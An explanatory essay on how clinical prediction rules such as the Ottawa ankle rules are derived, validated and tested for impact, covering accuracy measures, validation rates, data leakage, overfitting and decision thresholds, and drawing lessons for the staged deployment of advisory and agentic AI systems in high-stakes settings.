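# Lessons from validating clinical prediction rules for the staged deployment of AI in high-stakes settings

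## What clinical prediction rules are and the stages they pass through

A clinical prediction rule combines several findings about a patient, typically at least three, into an estimate of risk or a recommended action. The findings come from the patient's history, a physical examination or simple tests. Some rules estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while others estimate the chance of a later event or the chance that a treatment will work. Doctors routinely make such judgements from experience, but a rule puts the weighting in writing so that other people can test it. Medicine has about forty years of practice in testing these rules, and that record is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now advise people, or act for them, where errors have serious consequences.

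In *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) use a simple rule for predicting nausea and vomiting after surgery as an illustration. The rule starts from a constant and adds 1.27 if the patient is female, 0.65 if they have a history of nausea after surgery or of motion sickness, 0.72 if they do not smoke and 0.78 if they will receive opioids after the operation. If the total is *s*, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−s). Being female therefore multiplies the odds of nausea by e^1.27, or about 3.6, other things being equal. The anaesthetist must then decide how to act on the predicted probability.

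The Ottawa ankle rules, which Canadian emergency physicians developed in the early 1990s, give the doctor a yes-or-no answer about whether to order an X-ray instead of a probability. A doctor who sees an adult with a newly injured ankle orders an ankle X-ray only if the patient has pain near the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and also meets one of two conditions. Either the bone is tender along the back edge or at the tip of a malleolus, or the patient could not bear weight just after the injury and still cannot in the emergency department. A companion rule covers X-rays of the midfoot. Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, suggest that busy clinicians may find a plain yes or no easier to use.

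Reilly and Evans (2006), in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice*, distinguish prediction rules from decision rules. A prediction rule in their narrower sense is "assistive" and gives a probability, on the assumption that better predictions will lead to better decisions. A decision rule is "directive" and recommends a course of action. Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, give the Wells score for blood clots in the leg as an assistive example and the Centor score for sore throat as a directive one. Much of the literature uses the two names interchangeably, which obscures the judgement needed to turn a probability into a recommendation. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which one acts, by weighing a missed case against an unnecessary test.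 A decision rule has that threshold built in, so the doctor using it may never notice the judgement behind it.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 1,000 adults arrive with an injured ankle and 100 of them have a fracture. A rule flags 95% of the fractures and clears 40% of the unbroken ankles. These figures are invented but fairly close to those in the Ottawa studies.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
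|---|---|---|---|
| Rule positive (X-ray) | 95 | 540 | 635 |
| Rule negative (no X-ray) | 5 | 360 | 365 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the rule flags (here 95 of 100, or 95%). Specificity is the share of people without it whom the rule clears (360 of 900, or 40%). Both measures group patients by whether the ankle is broken, which the doctor does not know, while predictive values group them by the rule's result, which the doctor has. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have a fracture (95 of 635, or 15%), and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not (360 of 365, or 98.6%).

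Predictive values depend on the case mix, the make-up of the group of patients on whom the rule is used. If the same rule were used in a hospital where 300 of the 1,000 patients had fractures, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it would clear 295 people, 15 of them with a fracture. The chance that a cleared patient has a fracture would rise from about 1 in 73 to about 1 in 20. The effect also appears in real data. In *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a study of 144 children and adolescents, about one in five had a fracture, and the positive predictive value was 35.8%, with a specificity of 54.8%.

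Two further measures matter for rules that give probabilities. Discrimination is how well a rule ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not, and researchers usually report it as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the rule gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a fracture than to a randomly chosen patient without one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The rule in the table, which can only sort people into two groups, has an AUC of 0.675.

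Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Suppose the rule predicts a 15% risk of fracture for patients it flags and 1.4% for patients it clears. Those predictions are right at the first hospital. At the second, 40% of flagged patients and 5% of cleared patients have fractures, so the predictions are much too low, even though the AUC is still 0.675. Good discrimination in a new place therefore doesn't guarantee that the predicted risks are accurate there.

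### Three stages and five levels of evidence

The accepted path for a clinical prediction rule has three stages. In derivation, researchers build the rule from data on one group of patients whose outcomes they know. External validation measures the finished rule's accuracy on data from people, places or periods not used to build it. An impact study compares decisions, costs or patient outcomes in care with and without the rule.

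Each stage addresses a question that the previous one leaves open. Any rule fits the patients used to develop it partly by chance, and only testing it on new patients can reveal this. Even an accurate rule may do no good, because doctors may ignore it, already decide as well without it, or trust it in cases it does not fit. Reilly and Evans write that without an impact analysis, clinicians cannot know whether using a rule will help or harm.

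Researchers developed this sequence gradually. Wasson and colleagues set out the first methodological standards in 1985. For *Clinical prediction rules* (1997), Laupacis, Sekar and Stiell searched four general medical journals for rules published from 1991 through 1994, found 30, and proposed revised standards. Almost all the rules seemed clinically sensible to them. But only one of 29 reports included a check of whether the findings used in the rule were reproducible, and the effect on practice had been measured prospectively for only one of the 30 rules. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* (2000), McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues turned the three steps into advice for doctors deciding whether to adopt a published rule. Cowley and colleagues note that Stiell and Wells would add three more stages: establishing that the rule is needed, working out its cost-effectiveness, and keeping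 it in use over the long term.

Reilly and Evans attached a permission to each grade of evidence. Their five levels, as Cowley and colleagues set them out, are these:

| Level | What researchers have shown | What a clinician may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Derivation | A multivariable model identifies the predictors, with blinded assessment of outcomes | Hold off: the rule needs validation before use in patient care |
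| 2. Narrow validation | The rule holds up prospectively in one setting | Use it cautiously, in patients like those who supplied the data |
| 3. Broad validation | The rule holds up in varied settings, with a wide range of patients and clinicians | Trust the accuracy of its predictions |
| 4. Narrow impact analysis | In one setting, using the rule improves clinicians' decisions | Let it inform decisions, cautiously, in similar settings |
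| 5. Broad impact analysis | In varied settings, using the rule improves clinicians' decisions | Use it in varied settings and expect care to benefit |

The largest step is from level 3 to level 4. At level 3 a doctor may believe the rule's prediction, but may use the rule to guide action only at level 4, after researchers have observed what happens when people follow it. Cowley and colleagues allow one arguable exception at the bottom of the scale, for a rule that its makers intend for a single setting. The levels specify kinds of study, but not how accurate a rule must be or how large an improvement must be to count.

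The medical literature also contains a competing numbering in which level 1 is the best. McGinn and colleagues give that grade to rules validated in a new clinical setting. *Systematic review of risk assessment tools for post-discharge mortality among children* reserves it for rules that have also gone through an impact analysis. That review applies recommendations from the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, the body behind the McGinn guide. A claim of "level 1 evidence" for a rule can therefore refer to the highest or the lowest grade, depending on the scale.

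### How the Ottawa ankle rules completed the path

Few rules get as far as an impact study. The ankle rules did, and they are the standard example. They were meant to reduce unnecessary X-rays. Nearly everyone who came to an emergency department with a hurt ankle used to get an X-ray, though most of these patients have no fracture.

*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) reports the derivation. After a pilot with 155 adults, emergency physicians at two university hospitals examined 750 more and recorded 32 standardised findings for each before the X-ray, so that the image could not influence the examination. The researchers checked how reliably physicians recorded each finding, then used logistic regression and recursive partitioning, a method that repeatedly splits patients into subgroups, to look for a combination of findings that caught every significant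 fracture. The resulting combination identified all 70 malleolar fractures in 689 ankle X-ray series, with a specificity of 40.1%, and would have avoided 36% of the ankle series. The companion rule identified all 32 midfoot fractures. Perfect sensitivity on these patients is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on new ones, because the researchers chose the criteria to catch these same fractures.

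The validation study, *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), had two parts. In the first, physicians applied the original rules to 1,032 new patients, and the team used the results to refine them. The later rules dropped the 1992 requirement to X-ray everyone aged 55 or over with pain near the malleoli, and use only tenderness and weight-bearing. When a validation study is used to change a rule, it becomes part of the derivation, so the team tested the refined version on a further 453 patients. Both parts used convenience samples from two university hospitals, which makes this narrow validation on the Reilly and Evans scale.

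The Ottawa rules performed worse at a large community teaching hospital than in the derivation study. Among 484 patients there, *Sensitivity of the Ottawa rules* found a sensitivity of 94.6% for ankle fractures (five of 93 missed) and 93.1% for midfoot fractures (two of 29 missed). Specificity for ankle fractures was 15.5%, compared with 40.1% in the derivation study, so the rules would have spared a smaller share of patients without ankle fractures an X-ray. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, nonetheless describe the earlier research as supporting the rules' accuracy in excluding fractures.

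*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (Stiell, McKnight and colleagues, 1994) was the first test of impact. It compared a university hospital that adopted the rules with a community hospital that did not, over the five months before and the five months after adoption, and included 2,342 adults. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% in relative terms at the first hospital and rose by 2% at the second. Among patients without a fracture, those who went home without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, compared with 116 minutes for those who were X-rayed, and were about as satisfied with their care. The rules caught all 74 malleolar fractures, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 95%, so the rules could still miss one fracture in twenty.

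Stiell and colleagues then introduced the rules at eight teaching and community hospitals, in a study of 12,777 patients. The intervention consisted only of a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and two posters per department. The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% in the year before to 60.9% in the year after, and it fell at every hospital. Neither study assigned hospitals or patients at random, though later trials did, and the larger one had no comparison hospital, so some other change over those years could explain part of the drop. A drop of that size across all eight hospitals, together with the contrast in the 1994 trial, makes that unlikely.

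The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on X-rays. The team telephoned patients after ten days and found that the emergency department had missed fractures in 7 of the 1,301 who had no X-ray (0.5%) and 3 of the 732 who had one (0.4%). All ten healed without lasting harm. But both groups were treated after the rules were introduced, and the team had no count of missed fractures from the year before. The study therefore shows that missed fractures were rare under the rules, but it cannot show directly that they were no more common than before.

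The ankle project is also not an independent test of the method. Stiell and Laupacis worked on both the eight-hospital trial and the 1997 standards, and Stiell and a third member of the ankle team, David Naylor, helped write the McGinn guide. The people who set the standards already knew that the ankle project had succeeded. Ankle injuries suit the method unusually well because they are common, an X-ray confirms or rules out a fracture within the hour, and a missed fracture seldom does lasting damage.

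### From rules to AI systems

An advisory AI system produces output that a person considers before acting. An agentic AI system takes actions itself, with or without a person approving each one. By these definitions, every clinical prediction rule is advisory, including decision rules. In the eight-hospital trial, treating physicians alone decided whether to order an X-ray. Even at level 5 on the Reilly and Evans scale, a rule is for a clinician to use. The scale has no level for a tool that orders or withholds the X-ray by itself.

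The trial gives some idea of the benefits and harms of letting physicians override the rules. In six of 1,090 important fractures, the physician read the rules as negative but ordered an X-ray anyway, mostly because of gross swelling, and so found the break. Physicians also ordered X-rays that were unnecessary under the rules in 4.9% of cases. Of the seven fractures missed in patients who had no X-ray, six involved physicians who had not used the rules or had misread them. Software that applied the criteria automatically might prevent some of those six errors, but it would miss the six fractures that physicians found by overriding the rules. No study of physicians using the rules can show whether the gain would outweigh the loss. What, then, should a developer have to show before an AI system is used where errors can do serious harm, and what more before anyone gives it greater authority?

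## How many rules complete each stage

A clinical prediction rule can fail in three ways. Researchers may never test it on new patients. They may test it and find that it predicts worse than it did on the patients used to build it. Or it may predict well, yet patients do no better when doctors use it. Going untested is by far the most common failure, though an untested rule might still be excellent, unlike one that did badly in a test. It also limits what researchers can learn about the other two failures, because figures for lost accuracy and disappointing trials come only from the minority of rules that were tested.

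### Rules followed after publication

In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) made the first such count across all fields of medicine. They randomly sampled 10,660 articles and found 109, published from 1995 to 2020, that introduced a rule built by regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several findings. They then searched for everything that had cited those articles by February 2022 and screened the 5,821 results.

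| Event after publication | Articles (of 109) | Estimated probability within ten years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in a review | 35 (32%) | 35% (24–45%) |
| External validation | 18 (17%) | 16% (8–23%) |
| Mention in a guideline or consensus statement | 9 (8%) | 9% (2–15%) |
| Impact study | 1 (1%) | 1% (0–4%) |

The ten-year estimates allow for the shorter follow-up of newer articles. Of the 109 articles, eight (7%) had validations only from researchers with no part in the original work, another eight only from teams that included an original author, and two had both. Fourteen articles included an external validation when they introduced the rule. Counting those, 25 (23%) had an external validation at some point. The rules in the other 77% remain at level 1 on the Reilly and Evans scale, where clinicians should hold off on using them.

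Only one rule had any impact studies, and its two were published six and eight years after the rule. Both studies linked recommended care to the predicted risk and reported better outcomes, but they used "pre-experimental" designs, a weak class that includes simple before-and-after comparisons. The definition of impact was also broad, since an economic analysis would have counted. Laupacis and colleagues had found that, of 30 rules from the early 1990s, impact had been measured prospectively for only one, so there is little sign of improvement.

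Some rules were used in clinics despite a lack of testing. Arshi and colleagues asked each of the 109 articles' authors whether anyone used their rule in ordinary care, and received answers for 34 articles (31%). Respondents reported clinical use for 17 of those 34, at a median of five sites. Only four of the 17 rules had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact study.

The low response rate makes the share in use very uncertain. Authors whose rules had caught on may have been more likely to reply, so half is probably too high. The share in use would be 16% if none of the rules from the other 75 articles reached a clinic, and 84% if all of them did. The figure of four in 17 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 50%. Even at the upper end, half of the rules in use would have had no later validation.

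The citation search may also have missed some tests. Arshi and colleagues note that such searches found only 20% to 54% of relevant studies in earlier evaluations. But those evaluations covered other kinds of research, and anyone who tests a rule has an obvious reason to cite the article that introduced it. If the search missed half of the validated rules, the true share would be about a third. The limit to regression matters more for AI, because Arshi and colleagues did not follow up the 113 articles in the same random sample that introduced rules built by machine learning or other methods.

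Clinical guidelines recommend some rules with weak evidence. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for prediction models in clinical practice guidelines for cardiovascular diseases*, examined 46 guidelines that supported 57 rules, nearly always with a moderate or strong recommendation. Only 23 of the 57 development studies (40%) had a low risk of bias, and some strong recommendations were based only on expert opinion. A biased development study makes a rule more likely to predict poorly for new patients, though it does not prove that the rule is inaccurate.

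*The Inclusion and Intended Use of Prediction Models in Clinical Guidelines* (2026) covers 20 guidelines in five areas of medicine. The guidelines named nine rules, which researchers had validated in a total of 59 studies. But the guidelines typically recommended the rules for different patients, settings or moments in care from those in the original research. A rule can therefore have been validated several times, but never for the use that a guideline recommends.

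### The number of rules and earlier counts

*Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Smits and colleagues, 2025) used the same sample to estimate how many rules researchers have published. It multiplied the share of eligible articles in each year's sample by that year's total search results, then corrected for articles the search would miss. This gave about 83,000 articles introducing regression-based rules between 1995 and 2020, or 148,000 with other methods included. Extending the trend beyond the sampled years, to cover 1950 to 2024, gave rougher totals of about 157,000 and 248,000.

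The same method gives an estimate of about 36,000 external validation articles published between 1995 and 2020, or one for every four articles that introduced a rule. Far more rules would have been tested if these validations had been spread evenly, but 25 of the 66 validation articles in the follow-up study concerned a single rule. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* reports a similar concentration, with 16 validations of one index in ten countries.

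Older counts are somewhat higher. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) traced 127 new rules and found an external validation for 32 (25%). Entirely different authors had validated 22 (17%), and the chance of such a validation within five years was 16%. *Predictors for independent external validation of cardiovascular risk clinical prediction rules* (Ban, Stevens and Perera, 2018) used a stricter standard, which excluded validations by anyone who had ever published with the developers. It found an independent validation for 29 of 125 rules, with an estimated chance of 11% within five years and 24% within ten. Both studies used selected sets of rules, while Arshi and colleagues sampled at random, which may explain part of the difference.

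Reviews of single conditions vary more. In *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short- and Long-Term Outcomes*, which covers diabetes in pregnancy, 12 of 103 rules had been externally validated, none by independent researchers. In the end-of-life review, 46% had been externally validated, but this share is inflated because 11 of the 35 validated rules entered the review only through their validation studies.

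### AI devices and registered trials

An AI medical device authorised for sale is meant for use, while a published rule may be only an exercise, so counts of the two have different starting points. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They collected trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched the medical literature for each device by name. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), posted results for 12 and an evaluation of patient-centred outcomes for three (0.2%).

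A trial counted as patient-centred only if its primary endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness, readmission or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials the primary endpoint was accuracy or another surrogate. Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which the maker must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to run a new prospective trial.

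The other 1,354 devices are not necessarily untested. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes a separate analysis of 903 devices, of which 505 (56%) had a clinical performance study available at clearance. Such a study can show that a device is accurate without showing that patients benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' internal tests. In *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, they told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since manufacturers report to the agency in ways that clinicians cannot see. The team did not count trials of devices without AI, so their result does not show that AI devices are worse in this respect.

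Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, identified 8,532 AI studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026. Of these, 3,259 (38%) applied a system to existing data. Another 1,802 (21%) were silent trials, in which the system runs on live cases but staff don't see its outputs, and 3,368 (39%) tested a system that gave advice to clinicians or patients.

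That last group is about a hundred times as large as the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to devices. The two sets may cover mostly different systems, since academic and non-profit bodies sponsor 83% of Rokach's trials and industry sponsors 94% of the device trials. The search for device trials may also have missed many of them. Rokach's figures cannot give a completion rate, because trial registers don't include systems that nobody tests.

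The stage counts are also rough. Rokach used language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, to select the trials and label them from their descriptions. One set of labels put six trials at the semi-autonomous stage, in which a system adjusts treatment without a person approving each change. Another set put 184 trials at the equivalent level of autonomy, most of them for controlling blood glucose in diabetes. Rokach attributes the difference to inconsistent wording in the register and trusts the higher number. Because the counts differ thirtyfold for such a distinctive kind of trial, the labels for less distinctive trials are hard to trust.

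### Whether untested rules deserve a test

Some untested rules are probably better abandoned than validated. Forike and colleagues responded to the Siontis count with a letter titled "External validation is only needed when prediction models are worth it". The reply's title called for "more rigorous, not less" validation. The amount of duplication gives the critics some support. *Why do authors derive new cardiovascular clinical prediction rules* (Ban, Wallace and colleagues, 2017) cites a search that found 64 similar rules for heart failure prognosis. If two or three of those work well, testing the rest would mostly waste effort, and a low validation rate could reflect sensible selection.

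The author survey counts against that explanation. If researchers were choosing the worthwhile rules to test, nearly all the rules in clinical use would have been tested, but only four of 17 were tested after publication. Scientific merit also seems to have had limited influence on which rules researchers tested. In the sample that Arshi and colleagues followed, neither the size of the development study nor whether it reported accuracy was clearly associated with later validation. Articles that presented the rule in a usable form, such as a full formula or a points score, were followed by validation at about four times the rate of the others. Ban, Stevens and Perera did find that rules from larger studies were independently tested sooner, but so were rules published in prominent journals.

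Unpublished local tests are a stronger reason to be cautious about the counts. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology policy office, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 82% of those hospitals evaluated their AI for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. Few of these checks are likely to appear in a journal. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and fewer of them checked all or most of their models.

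Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes another survey, in which 61% of hospitals with such models had tested accuracy on their own data. That is the most relevant validation for a hospital's own patients, but the next buyer learns nothing from a bad result if the hospital doesn't share it. Even thorough local testing of accuracy would do little to fill the gap in impact studies.

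### Why new rules outnumber tests

A researcher can develop and publish a new rule using an existing dataset and standard software. Testing someone else's rule takes similar work and brings less credit for originality. Arshi and colleagues suspect that funders make this worse by favouring novelty. Ban, Wallace and colleagues found that 33 (39%) of 85 articles introducing heart and circulation rules cited no earlier rule, although 91% of the authors who answered their survey agreed that citing earlier rules was important.

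In 44 articles, authors did explain why existing rules were inadequate. In 31 of these, they cited a problem with how the rules were built, such as a missing predictor or an irrelevant outcome. In eight, they cited a lack of evidence for the existing rules, although a new rule starts with even less evidence. Many developers also make outside testing impossible, because nobody else can calculate a rule's predictions without its complete formula or an equivalent score. Only 37 of the 109 articles in the random sample gave the complete formula.

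Companies face different pressures. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward FDA clearance more than evidence of benefit, and that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of their effect on outcomes. Trials are expensive, and by the time one ends the company may have replaced the version under test. The team did not measure how much each pressure matters, but together these pressures mean that a company with clearance and customers has little to gain from a trial and could lose sales if the result is bad.

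Before building anything, an AI developer can remove some of these obstacles by deciding who will run and pay for the external validation and the impact study. A developer of commercial software can do the equivalent of publishing the formula by giving outside researchers access to the exact version on sale and letting them publish whatever they find.

Abulibdeh and colleagues would require three steps of testing: validation on existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. The order is sensible, but the sample sizes are not safe targets. The team defends the figure of 500 by noting that most current trials are smaller, but the size of current trials has no bearing on how many patients a trial needs. Suppose 5% of patients die under usual care and an AI system would cut that to 4%.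 A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Developers therefore have to calculate the sample size for each system from how common the outcome is and the smallest benefit that would matter.

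## Deriving a rule and fixing the decision it will serve

Most published rules complete only the derivation stage, and mistakes there affect every later test. Derivation begins with a description of the decision that the rule will support, written before any statistical work.

### The decision, the user and the moment of use

Cowley and colleagues suggest that a new rule is most valuable when a decision is difficult, when doctors demonstrably miss the condition, and when a wrong diagnosis has serious consequences. They advise researchers to look for existing rules first and try them on their own data. Saving effort can also justify a rule. The Ottawa ankle rules, for example, were meant to reduce X-rays that physicians ordered even though most of them thought a fracture highly unlikely. Emergency physicians would use the rules straight after the examination to decide whether to order an X-ray.

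The timing of a prediction matters because the patient's record grows as care proceeds. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, ask developers to specify the patients, the stage of care, the outcome, how far ahead the model predicts and how often it updates. A model that accurately predicts complications after a surgeon has ordered a scan may help to rank patients by urgency, but that accuracy is not evidence that it could have warned the surgeon before the scan was ordered.

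For an AI system, the equivalent is a written statement of intended use. It should name the users, the people affected, the point at which the system gives its output, the action that follows and the requests that are out of scope. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about how to configure a clinical research platform. Zhou counts it as a failure if the assistant gives a treatment recommendation when asked for one, even if the advice is correct. Without a written scope, a tester would have no grounds for calling that answer a failure. For an agentic system, the statement must also list which actions the system may take alone and which need a person's approval.

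### Judging the outcome

Researchers next define the outcome and decide who will judge it. The judge should not know the patient's predictor values. If a radiologist reads a doubtful line on an X-ray as a fracture because they know the ankle was tender over the bone, tenderness will look like a better predictor than it is. Cowley and colleagues call this incorporation bias and accept that it is sometimes unavoidable, because some conditions have no test and specialists diagnose them from all the available information.

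Outcomes taken from hospital records have a related problem, because they depend partly on what staff did. The time of a patient's first antibiotic, for example, records when staff responded to an infection, which may be hours after it became recognisable. Treatment also changes outcomes. If early antibiotics save some patients, a model trained on hospital records estimates the risk of death under existing care, not the risk without treatment.

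Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they write an answer key. Experts who see the system's answer before giving their own may be drawn towards it, so they should judge each case before seeing it. If another AI model does the grading, people need to check a sample of its grades.

### Predictors that contain the answer

Every predictor must be available when the prediction is made. Hospital staff assign discharge codes after a patient's stay, so a model that uses them to predict an event during the stay is using information from the future, which is a form of data leakage. Such a model typically has very high accuracy on old records but loses it in live use. Developers can catch the problem earlier by reconstructing each record as it stood at the time of the prediction.

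That check does not catch predictors that encode a clinician's existing suspicion. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a lactate test. The order is in the record at the time of the prediction, so using it is not leakage. But a model that relies on the order is relying on the doctor's suspicion, and it will be least useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to published results for models that used the full record.

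Yang and colleagues would look for this error by choosing an observable sign of suspicion, such as the first relevant test order, and measuring accuracy only on predictions made before it. The AUC of an early version of the Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system, fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning. A similar check on an updated version lowered its AUC by only about 0.02. Such a drop doesn't measure exactly how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement, because the remaining predictions cover a different mix of patients and doctors may have been suspicious before they ordered anything. But an AUC of 0.47 is still no better than chance, which rules out any claim that the early version could warn staff before they noticed a problem.

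The same error can occur outside medicine. A fraud detector trained on bank records could learn to rate an account as probably fraudulent when an investigator has already requested extra documents.

### Enough events and an estimate of optimism

Overfitting occurs when a rule reflects chance patterns in the derivation data as well as real ones. The risk depends heavily on the number of outcome events. A dataset of 10,000 patients with 20 deaths contains little information about who dies. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each predictor that researchers consider, including those they later drop. Cowley and colleagues report that simulation studies disagree about this threshold. One found that fewer than ten events per predictor can be acceptable, and another found that rare predictors need 20 or more.

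By that standard the Ottawa ankle study was small, with only about two malleolar fractures for each finding its researchers recorded. Later studies still found that the rule had high sensitivity, so a low ratio is a warning sign but does not prove that a rule will fail.

Some common shortcuts make a rule less reliable. Researchers often keep only those predictors that are statistically significant on their own, so chance influences which ones enter the rule. They split continuous measurements such as age into two groups, which discards information. They also drop patients with missing data, although those patients usually differ from the rest.

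Optimism is the gap between a rule's accuracy on its derivation data and the accuracy it would have on new patients of the same kind. Cowley and colleagues prefer to estimate it by bootstrapping, which works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole derivation on that sample, including the choice of predictors.
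3. Measure the resulting rule's AUC on the new sample and on the original patients, and note the difference.
4. Do this about 500 times and average the differences.

Suppose the original rule has an AUC of 0.80, and the repeated rules average 0.82 on their own samples and 0.76 on the original patients. The optimism is 0.06, so the corrected AUC is 0.74. If researchers skip the choice of predictors in step 2, they will usually underestimate the optimism, because that choice is a large source of overfitting. They also cannot use bootstrapping to learn how the rule would perform in another hospital, since every sample comes from the same patients.

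### How common these errors are

PROBAST is a checklist of 20 questions about a prediction study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. One unfavourable answer puts a rule at high risk of bias, meaning its reported accuracy may be systematically wrong. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) applied the checklist to 102 rules for heart disease, stroke and related conditions, and rated 98 at high risk, mainly because of faults in the analysis.

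They then applied a six-question version to all 556 externally validated rules in their registry and rated 527 (95%) at high risk. To see whether the ratings mattered, they measured how much of its derivation AUC above 0.5 each rule lost on new patients, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 counts as a 50% loss. The median loss was 11.7% for high-risk rules and 0.9% for low-risk ones. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the gap was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6). For a rule with a derivation AUC of 0.90, that gap is about 0.07 in validation AUC.

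The comparison includes very few good rules, with only 28 of the 1,147 validations coming from the low-risk group. More than a quarter of validations of high-risk rules showed no loss at all, so a high-risk rating is not enough reason to reject a rule. Because 95% of rules are rated high-risk, the rating also cannot help much in choosing among them. The number of faults is more informative, because Venema and colleagues found that high-risk rules with fewer faults generally lost less.

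*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original checklist and covers both regression and machine learning, with 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation. According to the summary in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, it covers whether predictors are available at the time of use and whether data leakage is likely. The original checklist took Venema's team up to an hour per rule. An AI developer can spend that long before release, and should have someone outside the project answer the questions.

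### Deriving the threshold from the harms

A decision threshold follows from how bad each kind of error is. Let *H* be the harm of acting on someone who does not have the condition, and *B* the benefit of acting on someone who does. For a person with risk *p*, acting has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. These are equal when *p*/(1 − *p*) = *H*/*B*, so the threshold is *H*/(*H* + *B*). A threshold of 10% means that the benefit of acting on one true case equals the harm of nine false alarms.

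Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They suppose that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of women whose cancer is detected, so the benefit of detection is 80. They also assume that 5% of women who have unnecessary surgery would have a serious complication, so the harm of that surgery is 5. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

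Many researchers instead pick the threshold that gives the best-looking result in their data. For ADNEX, a threshold of 31% minimises total errors, but minimising total errors means counting a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Moving from 6% to 31% raises specificity from 61% to 85% but lowers sensitivity from 98% to 88%. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, 410 of them with cancer, the higher threshold would miss about 41 more cancers and avoid about 142 unnecessary operations. On the harm estimates above, about 33 more women would die or become severely ill because of missed cancers, while about seven fewer would have serious complications.

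A threshold chosen from the data is also unstable. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers drew 1,000 simulated studies of 100 people each from a pool of 13,255 and chose the best cutoff for a postnatal depression questionnaire in each study. The chosen cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 points, and the studies overstated sensitivity by an average of seven percentage points. With 1,000 people per study, the range narrowed to between 8 and 13 points and the overstatement fell to one percentage point. Levis and colleagues found the same kind of exaggeration for the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire. Real studies of depression screening have a median of 194 participants, which is closer to the size of the smaller simulated studies.

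*Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* adds that a published cutoff often reflects little more than the middle of the group studied. A doctor who applies it to other patients may be basing treatment on whether they are above that group's average.

Researchers disagree about when to settle the threshold. Wynants and colleagues argue that no single value suits every clinic, and that fixing one before researchers have thoroughly tested the model is premature. They would report results for a range of reasonable thresholds and choose later. That works for a model that only reports a risk, but software that acts on its own needs a threshold before its first live test. Its developer should therefore write down the relative harms and a plausible range of thresholds during derivation, then fix one value before collecting the next set of data.

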